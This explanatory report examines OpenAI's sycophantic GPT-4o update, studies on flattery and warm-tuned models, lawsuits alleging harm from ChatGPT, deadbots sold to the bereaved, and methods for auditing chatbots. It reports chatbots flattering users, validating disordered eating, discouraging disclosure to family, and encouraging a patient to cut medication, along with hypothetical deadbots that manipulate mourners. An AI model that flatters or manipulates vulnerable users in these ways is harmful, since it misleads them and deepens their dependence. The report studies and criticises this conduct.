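OpenAI did not give the real weights. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI had written earlier the same week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models.

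### Users returned more often, but testers had doubts

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff talk to the model, and tries it on a small number of users in an A/B test. The update did well on the automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

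In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and tested the best few on users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned had by then become an important measure at OpenAI. The article does not give the size of the gain or show whether it came from many users or a few.

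The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, in which case the people who approved the release may not have known about the team's concerns.

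OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and that ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

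That earlier version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

Training taught the model to flatter users, and a version that did so performed better in the A/B test. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting it, and the company's guidelines discouraged flattery. But people at OpenAI chose to release that version after colleagues had expressed doubts, so the company can't attribute the outcome to the software alone.

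### Why an anxious user may reward the wrong answer

Suppose a woman lies awake worrying that she has offended a friend, and asks ChatGPT about it. It could tell her she did nothing wrong, or suggest calling the friend in the morning. The table gives invented levels of worry out of 10.

| Answer | Before | Right after | Next evening | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures her | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
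| Suggests ringing the friend | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Reassurance looks four points better if she rates the answer straight away. A week later it is six points worse, but she has already given her rating. Her worry has also come back by the next evening, which gives her a reason to return. Ratings and daily returns would therefore both favour the answer that helps her less. The relief may also strengthen her habit of asking.

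Reassurance is sometimes what a person needs. If someone asks whether a harmless spider is dangerous, the comforting answer is also the correct one. But users can also give a thumbs-up to false reassurance, so the rating doesn't show whether the answer was correct.

People who often seek reassurance may also have more influence on training, because they may give more ratings. If 5% of users each give ten times as many ratings as each other user, they supply about 34% of all ratings. OpenAI doesn't mention correcting for this in its accounts. It also gives no evidence there that HH singled out vulnerable users, as the laboratory chatbot did. However, OpenAI did find that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

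OpenAI's explanation is consistent with this example. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### How flattering advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested both the effect of sycophancy and whether people like it. On average, the 11 models tested, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, selecting only posts where the community had judged against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

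The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
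| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effects on real conflicts were about one point and half a point on seven-point scales. Half of the participants who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault in messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% of the others.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted them more and were more inclined to return for similar advice. A company that chose between these two chatbots by users' approval or return visits, as OpenAI did with its candidates, would probably have picked the sycophantic one.

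The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, only one that disapproved of what participants had done, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so the results show that advice changed people's judgements, but not which judgements were right. The imagined disputes are clearer on this point because a crowd had already judged the participant's side to be wrong. All three experiments measured intentions shortly after one exchange, and people may later cool down and apologise anyway.

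Telling participants that an AI had written the advice did not reduce its influence. The effects also held across personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Sycophancy can therefore mislead a calm person with no obvious weakness. That is harmful, but it is exploitation only when the flattery works through a state such as anxiety or dependence.

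### Models trained to be warmer make more mistakes

A company may get a more agreeable chatbot without training it on users' approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies.

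The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, before and after the training. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Question | Extra errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11 |
| User expresses admiration for the model | 5.2 |

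The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. The rise for sad users matters most here because people often turn to a friendly chatbot when they feel low.

To check that retraining alone did not cause the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations, this time in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smallest model's score dropped on one test. A company relying on such tests could easily miss the warm models' extra errors, much as OpenAI's automated tests failed to detect HH's flattery.

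The researchers suggest that models learn from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. A more direct explanation is that their recipe for warmth included "validating language", so the training may partly have taught the models to validate people, including their beliefs. Either explanation would concern a company that only wants its chatbot to sound kind. No users talked to the models in the study, so it does not show whether people would believe the wrong answers or act on them.

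### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

Unlike those two studies, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed people over time. In this trial, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

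At the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

The table gives coefficients from the researchers' regressions, which also controlled for people's starting scores. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

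| Outcome | Scale | Engaging voice compared with text | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising | 0–5 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The coefficients in the two columns cannot be compared in size, because one column gives differences between groups and the other gives slopes against time spent.

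People assigned to the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than those who typed, which is a result a product team might want. They were less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time, so a more humanlike design did not simply create more dependence. But this comparison may favour the voice too much. If longer use increases dependence, adjusting for time leaves out the harm the voice does by making people talk longer.

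Unexpectedly, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot more for decisions and problem-solving than for comfort.

The finding about heavy use is a correlation, because participants decided how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, but someone whose month went badly may have turned to ChatGPT more. Randomly limiting some people's daily time could test whether heavy use was the cause. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

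The paper appeared in March 2025, and four of its 11 authors worked at OpenAI. The company therefore had some evidence, a month before it released HH, that its heaviest users fared worst. This was a reason to be careful about treating users' more frequent return as success, although it did not show that frequent use was harmful.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Altman wrote that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Clinicians told the newspaper that this might understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But a chatbot won't necessarily trigger delusions in people who are prone to them, and the newspaper's count doesn't show how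 many of these crises would have happened anyway.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. Raine had been discussing suicide with it since March, so the late-April update can't explain how those conversations began. OpenAI denied responsibility but acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

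Seven more parties sued that November, according to PolitiFact. Others followed in 2026:

- **July.** Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleged that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking medical help for symptoms including dizziness, and that he then had a life-threatening blood clot in his lung. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional medical care.
- **16 October.** Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself after philosophical conversations that allegedly convinced him life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering.
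- **27 October.** The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, alleged that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide this from her doctors. She died in February. OpenAI called the case "heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention.

These are claims by one side, and Business Standard cautions that neither the sycophancy study nor the warmth study proves what caused Wan's death. Repeated reassurance about worrying symptoms would fit sycophancy, but a model can also give bad medical advice because it is wrong about medicine. Full transcripts would help distinguish these explanations, especially if they show the chatbot giving sound advice and dropping it when she objected.

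The October plaintiffs' lawyers expect their cases to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco on the design and release of GPT-4o. Courts there and elsewhere have to consider whether ChatGPT is a product that can be defective or a service that provides information. What OpenAI knew may also matter for the negligence claims. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, studied how vulnerable people used its technology. She told the New York Times that some harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

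### What OpenAI changed, and what outsiders can check

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to improve its A/B tests, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to have some volunteers try new versions before release. OpenAI did not promise in either of its accounts to stop training on thumbs ratings.

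Long-term satisfaction should be a better measure of whether ChatGPT helps people than a rating given seconds after an answer. But a dependent user may stay satisfied for months, and someone who has been harmed may no longer be available to ask. OpenAI could reduce the first problem by asking people, a week after they sought advice, whether it had helped and whether they wanted to rely on ChatGPT less.

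In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. The MIT laboratory behind the four-week trial also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still struggled with people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI added prompts to take breaks and began searching conversations for signs of self-harm. It also estimated how many of its users were unusually attached to ChatGPT.

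Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That growth could come from new users, without anyone becoming more dependent, or from existing users coming back more often.

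OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company wants to help users thrive and looks at whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The woman worried about her friend also comes back every night. Her visits show that ChatGPT relieves her worry for a while, but she might prefer an answer that ended it.

Outsiders can test how a released model behaves. They can give it the Reddit disputes that Cheng's team used, or add a sad remark to a medical question, and compare the answers with those of earlier models. But they have to rely on OpenAI, employees willing to talk, or documents that emerge in court to learn how much weight thumbs ratings now have in training, how the company measures long-term satisfaction, and whether it has blocked a launch because testers were uneasy.

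The most useful disclosure would be the return rates from each A/B test, broken down by how much people already used ChatGPT. If a new version mainly raises the return rate among people who visited about once a week, it may simply be more useful. If most of the gain comes from people who already talk to it for hours a day, OpenAI should find out whether they want to spend that much time on it before releasing the version to everyone.

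## Simulations of the dead sold to the bereaved

A deadbot is a chatbot or avatar that imitates a particular dead person. Mourners already love that person, so the company does not have to build an attachment, which may take months when a companion app uses an invented character. Grief may also leave mourners unable to judge the purchase.

### How companies make and sell deadbots

The customer supplies text messages, emails, letters or voice recordings, often with a written description of the dead person's character. The service feeds this material to a language model and tells it to answer as that person would. If the service offers speech, another program learns the voice from recordings and reads the answers aloud.

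Some older bots could only repeat what their subjects had written. Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025) describes one that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made in 2018, which answered questions with quotations from his father's papers. A language model writes new sentences, so it can discuss things the dead person never heard of, but it can also invent events. The magazine's reporter used a service called Project December to imitate a dead father from about a dozen emails and letters and a 100-word description. Some replies sounded like him, and others read like a news story.

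Companies that offer simulations of the dead can charge a subscription, sell extras such as voice calls, or carry advertising. Re;memory costs $24 a month for three avatars and Séance AI costs $19.99 a month, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026). People can also use ordinary companion apps to simulate the dead. Rolling Stone's *KI-Chatbots halten Verstorbene am Leben. Aber sollten sie das?* describes Anthony, a 55-year-old American laboratory technician who spent $30 on the companion platform Botify to recreate his cousin.

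Customers may learn little from the contract about what happens to this material. *Security and privacy implications of AI-mediated grief* (Ali and Weiss, 2026) examined the legal documents and stated features of Replika, Eternos and HereAfter AI, but did not test the services. All three had weak identity checks, which could let users impersonate someone else, and were unclear about which outside companies receive users' data.

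Many mourners never buy a specialised product. Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 users in China for *Remember You*, and 20 of them had used a general-purpose chatbot such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. These mourners get the behaviour the company trained into the chatbot for all its users, including any tendency to flatter.

### What grief research says

According to the theory of continuing bonds (Klass, Silverman and Nickman, 1996), people commonly keep a relationship with the person they have lost, and this can help them. They visit graves, reread letters and talk to photographs. Psychologists no longer assume that healthy mourners must cut their ties with the dead. Krueger and Osler argue in *Communing with the dead online* (2022) that people have always used technology to grieve. Osler told Coda Story that someone can use a chatbot that simulates the dead person to adjust to the loss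 without denying it.

Undark's *Do ‘Griefbots’ Help Mourners Deal With Loss?* reports that a strong bond with the dead person helps mourners only when they can make sense of the death, and a convincing imitation of that person might make this harder.

The current American psychiatric manual allows a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder in an adult only if at least a year has passed since the death. The World Health Organization requires only six months. Under the American criteria, the person must also have longed for the dead person, or been preoccupied with them, nearly every day for the past month, and must have several other symptoms, such as numbness or a feeling that life is meaningless. A widow who talks to her husband's photograph every night in the first month does not have the disorder, and she may still not have it two years later if the habit comforts her and she can get on with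 her life.

Mary-Frances O'Connor, a clinical psychologist at the University of Arizona, describes grieving as learning. She told Scientific American that the brain encodes a loved person as permanently there and slowly has to learn otherwise. In an unpublished study, she and her colleagues asked widows and widowers to record their daily ups and downs. At first, thinking about their spouse brought more grief than they felt on other days. After two years, most reported less grief than average when they thought about their spouse.

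O'Connor considers people in the first shock of loss especially vulnerable, because many are physically convinced that the person is still present. In one study, about a third of people at this stage felt that the dead person had contacted them. Robert Neimeyer, a grief therapist at the University of Memphis, is also concerned about the 7% to 10% of bereaved people who are persistently insecure in their relationships. He thinks they are the most likely to use a deadbot addictively.

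### When recovery looks like a lost customer

If grief is learning, a deadbot could slow it by answering whenever the mourner seeks out the dead person. Suppose a widow's longing falls by 1% each evening she spends without her husband. It would halve in about 69 evenings. If she talks to his deadbot every other evening, and this relieves her longing for an hour but doesn't lastingly reduce it, halving would take about 138 evenings.

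The numbers are invented, and the effect could be the opposite. Neimeyer sometimes asks patients to imagine talking with the dead person as if that person had been healed of the pain they carried in life. If a deadbot similarly helped the widow settle an old quarrel, her longing might fade faster. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

A company with a retention target would have a reason to prefer that customers recover more slowly. Suppose it charges $20 a month, and one in six customers feels well enough to leave each month. The average customer then stays six months and pays $120. If a redesign cuts departures to one in twelve, the average customer stays a year and pays $240. The company could not tell from cancellation figures, any more than from session length, whether the redesign had made the conversations more worthwhile or kept people grieving.

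Users who want to cancel might also have to confront a "second death", warned Carla Sofka, who studies technology and grief at Siena College, as Undark reports. Suppose a man pays $20 a month for conversations that are now worth $5 to him, and deleting his wife's voice would hurt him as much as losing $180. He loses $15 a month by staying, so quitting is the better choice if he would otherwise stay for more than a year. But the pain would come today and the savings later, so he may keep putting it off. Delay would be especially likely in prolonged grief if the impatience that Maccallum and Bonanno found in choices about money extends to choices like this one.

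A company that sells simulations of the dead can influence how much cancelling hurts. If it lets a widower keep the recordings and transcripts, he loses less. If it warns him that his wife will be gone for ever, he will probably stay, and an A/B test would show that the warning reduces cancellations.

The company may also know the date of the death, the dead person's birthday and the couple's anniversary, and a message on one of those days would probably bring many customers back to the simulation. The message could still be welcome, since many people want to remember the dead on those days.

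A sales message in a dead person's voice would exploit the customer's trust in that person, which the company has not earned. A woman who would ignore a banner for a premium plan may find it harder to ignore a simulation of her mother saying "I would love to talk for longer", even if she knows that software wrote the sentence.

### Three fictional services

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) uses three fictional companies and their fictional customers to expose risks of this kind. The researchers chose products that were already technically possible and legal.

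MaNana is a hypothetical app that simulates dead grandmothers as chatbots, or "deadbots". Bianca, 35, enjoys calls with her grandmother's deadbot during a premium trial. When the trial ends, she can't afford the €50 monthly fee, so she uses the free version, which occasionally inserts advertisements into what the deadbot says. One evening, while she is making carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the deadbot suggests ordering it from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother's memory and wants to say goodbye properly, but the app lets her delete only her own account, not the deadbot.

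Bianca lost her grandmother seven years earlier and is no longer grieving, and the advertisement drives her away rather than persuading her to buy dinner. The story is therefore a better example of insulting the grandmother than of exploiting Bianca. A company that tested its advertisements would probably drop one this clumsy, and it would be more worrying if the advertisement sounded enough like the grandmother to persuade her.

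**Paren't** is for bereaved children. Anna, who is dying, trains a deadbot of herself for her eight-year-old son, Sam. When he later speaks of her in the past tense, it corrects him, saying "Mom will always be there for you." It then begins to describe meeting him in person. His father doesn't notice the boy's confusion because, like a company that treats engagement as benefit, he takes Sam's growing use of the app as a sign that it is helping.

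**Stay** lets people create their own deadbots before they die. Henry secretly makes one for his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, and pays for 20 years in advance. Simon ignores the invitation that arrives after the funeral, so the service sends him reminders and emails in his father's voice. Rebecca finds the deadbot comforting at first, then exhausting, and feels guilty about abandoning it. The company refuses to switch it off because its contract was with Henry.

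A retention target could easily produce the messages to Simon, since many companies write again to people who don't respond. It explains the refusal to shut down the deadbot less well, because the company already has Henry's money and would save the cost of running it. The problem with the refusal is that Henry could commit his children to a service they had never agreed to.

### What mourners say about using them

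Researchers have interviewed small groups of people who have actually tried such chatbots, and most of those people were glad they had.

| Participants | What they used | How long |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mourners | Characters on various apps; five talked to a simulation of the dead person | Mostly under a year |
| 26 users in China | Mostly general-purpose chatbots | 1 to 24 months |
| 16 volunteers | GPT-4, with a researcher passing on its replies | Two conversations of about 20 minutes |

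*The "Conversation" about Loss*, a 2023 study by Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, examined ten mourners who used chatbots. They rated the chatbots more highly than even close friends, Scientific American reports. The chatbots never hurried the mourners, one of whom said that "society doesn't really like grief". The mourners seemed to socialise more easily because they no longer worried about burdening anyone, though the researchers had expected them to withdraw from other people. None of them was confused about what they were talking to. Most used the chatbot as a temporary support while their grief was most intense, Xygkou told Undark.

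Li and Lan heard similar accounts. One woman had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the deadbot felt as though her grandmother was forgiving her, and it made her feel better even though she knew it wasn't real. Another woman called her deadbot a crutch that could support her for a moment. A third had told a friend about her grandfather's death, and the friend had replied only that what was done was done.

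These users also changed how their deadbots portrayed the dead. One corrected her deadbot whenever it did not sound like her father, but admitted that she was gradually forgetting his sterner side because she did not want him to be like that. A chatbot trained to please would suit her, but it might leave her with an inaccurate memory of him. Another user showed her deadbot an old photograph, and it described a windy day when the two had argued over a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten that day or the deadbot had made it up.

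Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, compared two versions of a deadbot. One spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips"), and the other described that person in the third person. Participants generally preferred the first. A 32-year-old woman said it gave her the closure she had badly needed. The paper describes the person she had lost variously as her grandmother, mother and sister. Another participant found the third-person version more lifelike, because her grandmother used to talk at her without stopping.

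Tone mattered more to participants than facts. They forgave invented details, but one man could not get back into the conversation after his stepfather's deadbot greeted him in words his stepfather would never have used. Several people also ignored the difference between the two versions, calling the chatbot "grandpa" even when it introduced itself as someone speaking about their grandfather.

Many participants worried about using a deadbot for longer. One man said he might not like the person he would become if he used it all the time. More often, participants feared for someone else, such as a brother who might become addicted to seeking an explanation for the death. Many of Li and Lan's participants, who had used their deadbots for at least a month, also knew they could come to rely on them too much.

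### How far these studies go

The comfort people reported is evidence of a benefit. They know whether a conversation relieved them, and they described specific things it let them do, such as apologising to someone who had died. Dismissing this because the grandmother was a simulation would be condescending.

The interviews can't show whether deadbots help people recover. Grief usually eases with time, and none of the studies compared users with similar mourners who had no deadbot. The participants were also willing to talk to a simulation or had kept using one. Someone who tried a deadbot once and found it horrible would be much less likely to take part.

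Small samples can also miss serious harm. If researchers studied five randomly chosen users and found that none had been harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 26 users, it could be as high as 11%.

The two studies also included almost none of the people whom O'Connor considers most vulnerable. Ten of the 16 volunteers and half of the Chinese users chose a grandparent. Across both studies, one participant had lost a romantic partner and none had lost a child, although these deaths are among the most likely to lead to prolonged grief. The volunteers had typically been bereaved for about five years, and only two had lost the person within the past year.

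The 16 volunteers were also not using a commercial product. A researcher read every reply before sending it, which took 60 to 90 seconds, and nobody asked the volunteers to subscribe. HealthDay's *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones* (2026) says in one place that most of them would try a deadbot again and in another that all of them would. In either case, their answers concern a free, supervised conversation.

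### Mourning a companion that a company has changed

A company can cause grief as well as sell to people who are already grieving. In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app. Users who thought of their companions as partners found them suddenly cold, and many described the change online as a bereavement. Users reacted similarly in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some users mourned it again.

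In both cases the distress began as soon as the product changed and affected many people at once, so the change was almost certainly the cause. Public posts don't show how common such grief was or how long it lasted, because the most upset users had the most reason to write. They also don't show that either company meant to hurt anyone. GPT-5 was safer in several respects, so a change that improves safety can also cause grief.

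*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on designing psychologically safe endings for relationships with AI companions, draws on Pauline Boss's idea of ambiguous loss. This is loss without a clear ending, as when a relative with dementia is physically present but no longer seems the same person. A Replika user could still open the app and see the same name and face, but the companion no longer behaved like the one she had known.

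Deadbots carry the same risk, because their makers often depend on another company's model. Project December first ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska write that OpenAI reportedly cut off its access in 2021 for breaking safety guidelines, and that the service had to suspend operations temporarily. It has since used several other models. A single wrong greeting spoiled the illusion for one of Manning's volunteers, so a new model could make a simulated mother unrecognisable overnight, even if the company kept all her letters.

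A company can also charge more to a customer who dreads this loss. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, so some people who missed the model had to pay to get it back, though the decision may have had ordinary reasons, such as the cost of running the model. A deadbot company could raise its price from $20 to $30 a month and lose few of its most attached customers.

### Opportunity is easier to document than exploitation

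None of this research documents a company using grief to keep a mourner subscribed or to sell something in a dead person's voice. The Cambridge researchers used hypothetical examples. The user studies covered how people said they felt, but not how companies set prices, chose messages or trained their models. Usage figures do not appear to be public, according to Undark, so outsiders would have trouble detecting any exploitation.

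Companies advertise deadbots for different lengths of use. Undark reports that Séance AI intended its deadbot for short-term use, to provide closure, whereas You, Only Virtual promised that customers would "never have to say goodbye". That promise is evidence that the business is built on continued contact, but not that it harms customers. Anthony still talks to the imitation of his cousin almost two years after his cousin's death. He told Rolling Stone that he knows he is only talking to a character, and the article gives no sign that he wants to stop. The article also reports that Meta has patented a way to simulate dead users' social media activity but says it will not build it.

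The closest documented tactic is companion apps' use of manipulative messages when users say goodbye. Talkie had one of the highest rates of these messages in the farewell audit, and three of Li and Lan's participants had made their deadbots on Xingye, its Chinese version. But the audit did not test whether a simulated mother would beg her daughter to stay. O'Connor told Scientific American that such a plea would increase the risk to people in early grief.

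### How to retire a deadbot

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to plan from the start for how a deadbot will end. They propose that a company delete a deadbot when the person who supplied the data asks, and automatically retire any that nobody has used for a set period. Hollanek suggested to the University of Cambridge that retiring a deadbot might include a digital funeral.

A farewell of this kind could make cancelling feel less like a second death, and it would have given Bianca what she wanted. But the company should not let the deadbot plead to be kept, because few people could calmly delete a simulated parent who was begging them not to. The company should also warn users before it automatically retires an inactive deadbot, and let them keep the transcripts. Otherwise, a man who opens the app only on his wife's birthday could lose the simulation of her because he was in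 hospital that day.

The researchers also propose mutual consent, under which both the dead person and the intended user must have agreed. They would confine deadbots to their own platforms, with no notifications elsewhere. Together these rules would have protected Simon, but they would not settle a disagreement between two siblings who had both consented if one later wanted the deadbot gone. The researchers reject a ban on deadbots of people who never gave permission, partly because a company could not easily verify permission. They suggest that companies ask customers whether they ever discussed the matter with the dead person.

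Disclaimers would probably help less. The ten mourners already knew they were talking to software, so they would have learned nothing new from China's required reminders that a companion is an AI. A warning about possible dependence might be more useful, especially if a recently bereaved person sees it before paying. Making the deadbot refer to the dead in the third person is also a weak safeguard, since Manning's volunteers talked to it as "grandpa" anyway.

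The case for an age limit is stronger, because nobody has shown that deadbots are safe for grieving children. Manning, who lost his sister when he was 11, told HealthDay it was "very scary" to imagine himself at that age, alone at night with a chatbot answering as her. But a rule covering only specialised services would miss most of the use that Li and Lan found. A child can ask a general-purpose chatbot to play her mother, so its maker would also have to recognise and handle such requests.

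Another proposal, from the technology ethicist Nora Lindemann, is to regulate deadbots as medical devices. Companies might then have to show that a deadbot helps mourners before selling it, which would supply much of the missing evidence. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think this is too restrictive, and also too narrow because it would cover only deadbots meant to help with grief. It might not cover a case like Bianca's, since she wanted company rather than treatment.

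A ban on advertising in a dead person's voice would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could create a deadbot and read what it says. Tactics for retaining customers are harder to police from outside, but changing how companies charge could weaken the incentive to use them. If a customer paid once for six months, the company would earn nothing extra by prolonging her grief during those months. It could still press her to renew, so the contract should end unless she chooses to continue, and she should be able to take her mother's letters, recordings and conversations when she leaves.

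## What audits, benchmarks and conversation logs can detect

An inspector who signs up for a deadbot can read its replies and spot an advertisement written in a dead mother's voice. A chatbot that behaves well with the inspector but badly with a few people in distress is much harder to catch. To show that optimisation led a product to exploit those people, an investigator needs evidence on four points.

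| What has to be shown | Evidence for it | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| The product treats people in a vulnerable state differently | Replies to pairs of messages that differ only in a sign of vulnerability | Anyone who can use the product |
| The treatment changes what they do | A randomised comparison | The company, or researchers with volunteers |
| They would reject it on reflection | Limits they have set, or surveys weeks later | The company, or researchers with volunteers |
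| Optimisation produced it | Versions of the product from before and after training or testing, with their scores | Usually only the company |

Evidence on one point can be strong while the others remain open. For instance, the audit of companion apps' farewells found manipulative replies to a simulated user who had no weaknesses to exploit. A system can also exploit vulnerable people without treating them differently, as when a shop shows everyone the same false timer but profits mainly from anxious shoppers. Harm is much harder to find, though, when the system does treat people differently.

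### How many chats an auditor has to read

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, they chat as often as everyone else, and half of their chats go wrong. Those failed chats make up 1% of the total, so an auditor who reads n random chats has a 0.99ⁿ chance of seeing none of them. With 200 chats, that chance is 13%. The auditor needs to read about 300 chats to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

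A small team could read 300 chats and expect to find about three bad replies, but it would probably take them for ordinary mistakes. If it knew which users were vulnerable, it would see that the bad replies occurred in about three of the six chats with vulnerable users and in none of the other 294. Outsiders rarely have that information. If the team overlooks half of the bad replies it reads, it needs about 600 chats to find three.

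A paired test is much more efficient. The auditor writes two versions of a conversation that differ only in one cue, such as a remark that the user has nobody else to talk to. If the cue triggers a bad reply half the time, ten pairs have a 99.9% chance of revealing at least one (1 − 0.5¹⁰).

A single bad reply doesn't prove that the cue caused it. If the cue made no difference, then in a pair where only one version went wrong, either version would be equally likely to be the bad one. The vulnerable user would get the bad reply in all of five such pairs only once in 32 times. With 20 pairs, the auditor has a 99% chance of seeing at least five where only the vulnerable user gets a bad reply, provided that the chatbot always behaves well without the cue.

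Auditors may struggle to guess which cue a chatbot responds to. The laboratory chatbot that singled out 2% of its users could also learn to do so from a favourite colour, which an auditor is unlikely to try. Software can test 50 likely cues with 20 pairs of conversations each, or 2,000 conversations, and then repeat any positive result with new pairs. But if the chatbot responds only to two cues together, those 50 cues make 1,225 combinations and require 49,000 conversations. An auditor would also struggle to imitate some cues, such as a year of remembered late-night chats.

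### Why benchmarks miss targeted harm

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers, so anyone can use it to compare models. *DarkBench* (2025), a benchmark for dark patterns in language models, acknowledges that its choice of patterns and prompts may reflect its designers' views about how chatbots should behave. This matters most for borderline replies, such as a companion app's "You're leaving already?"

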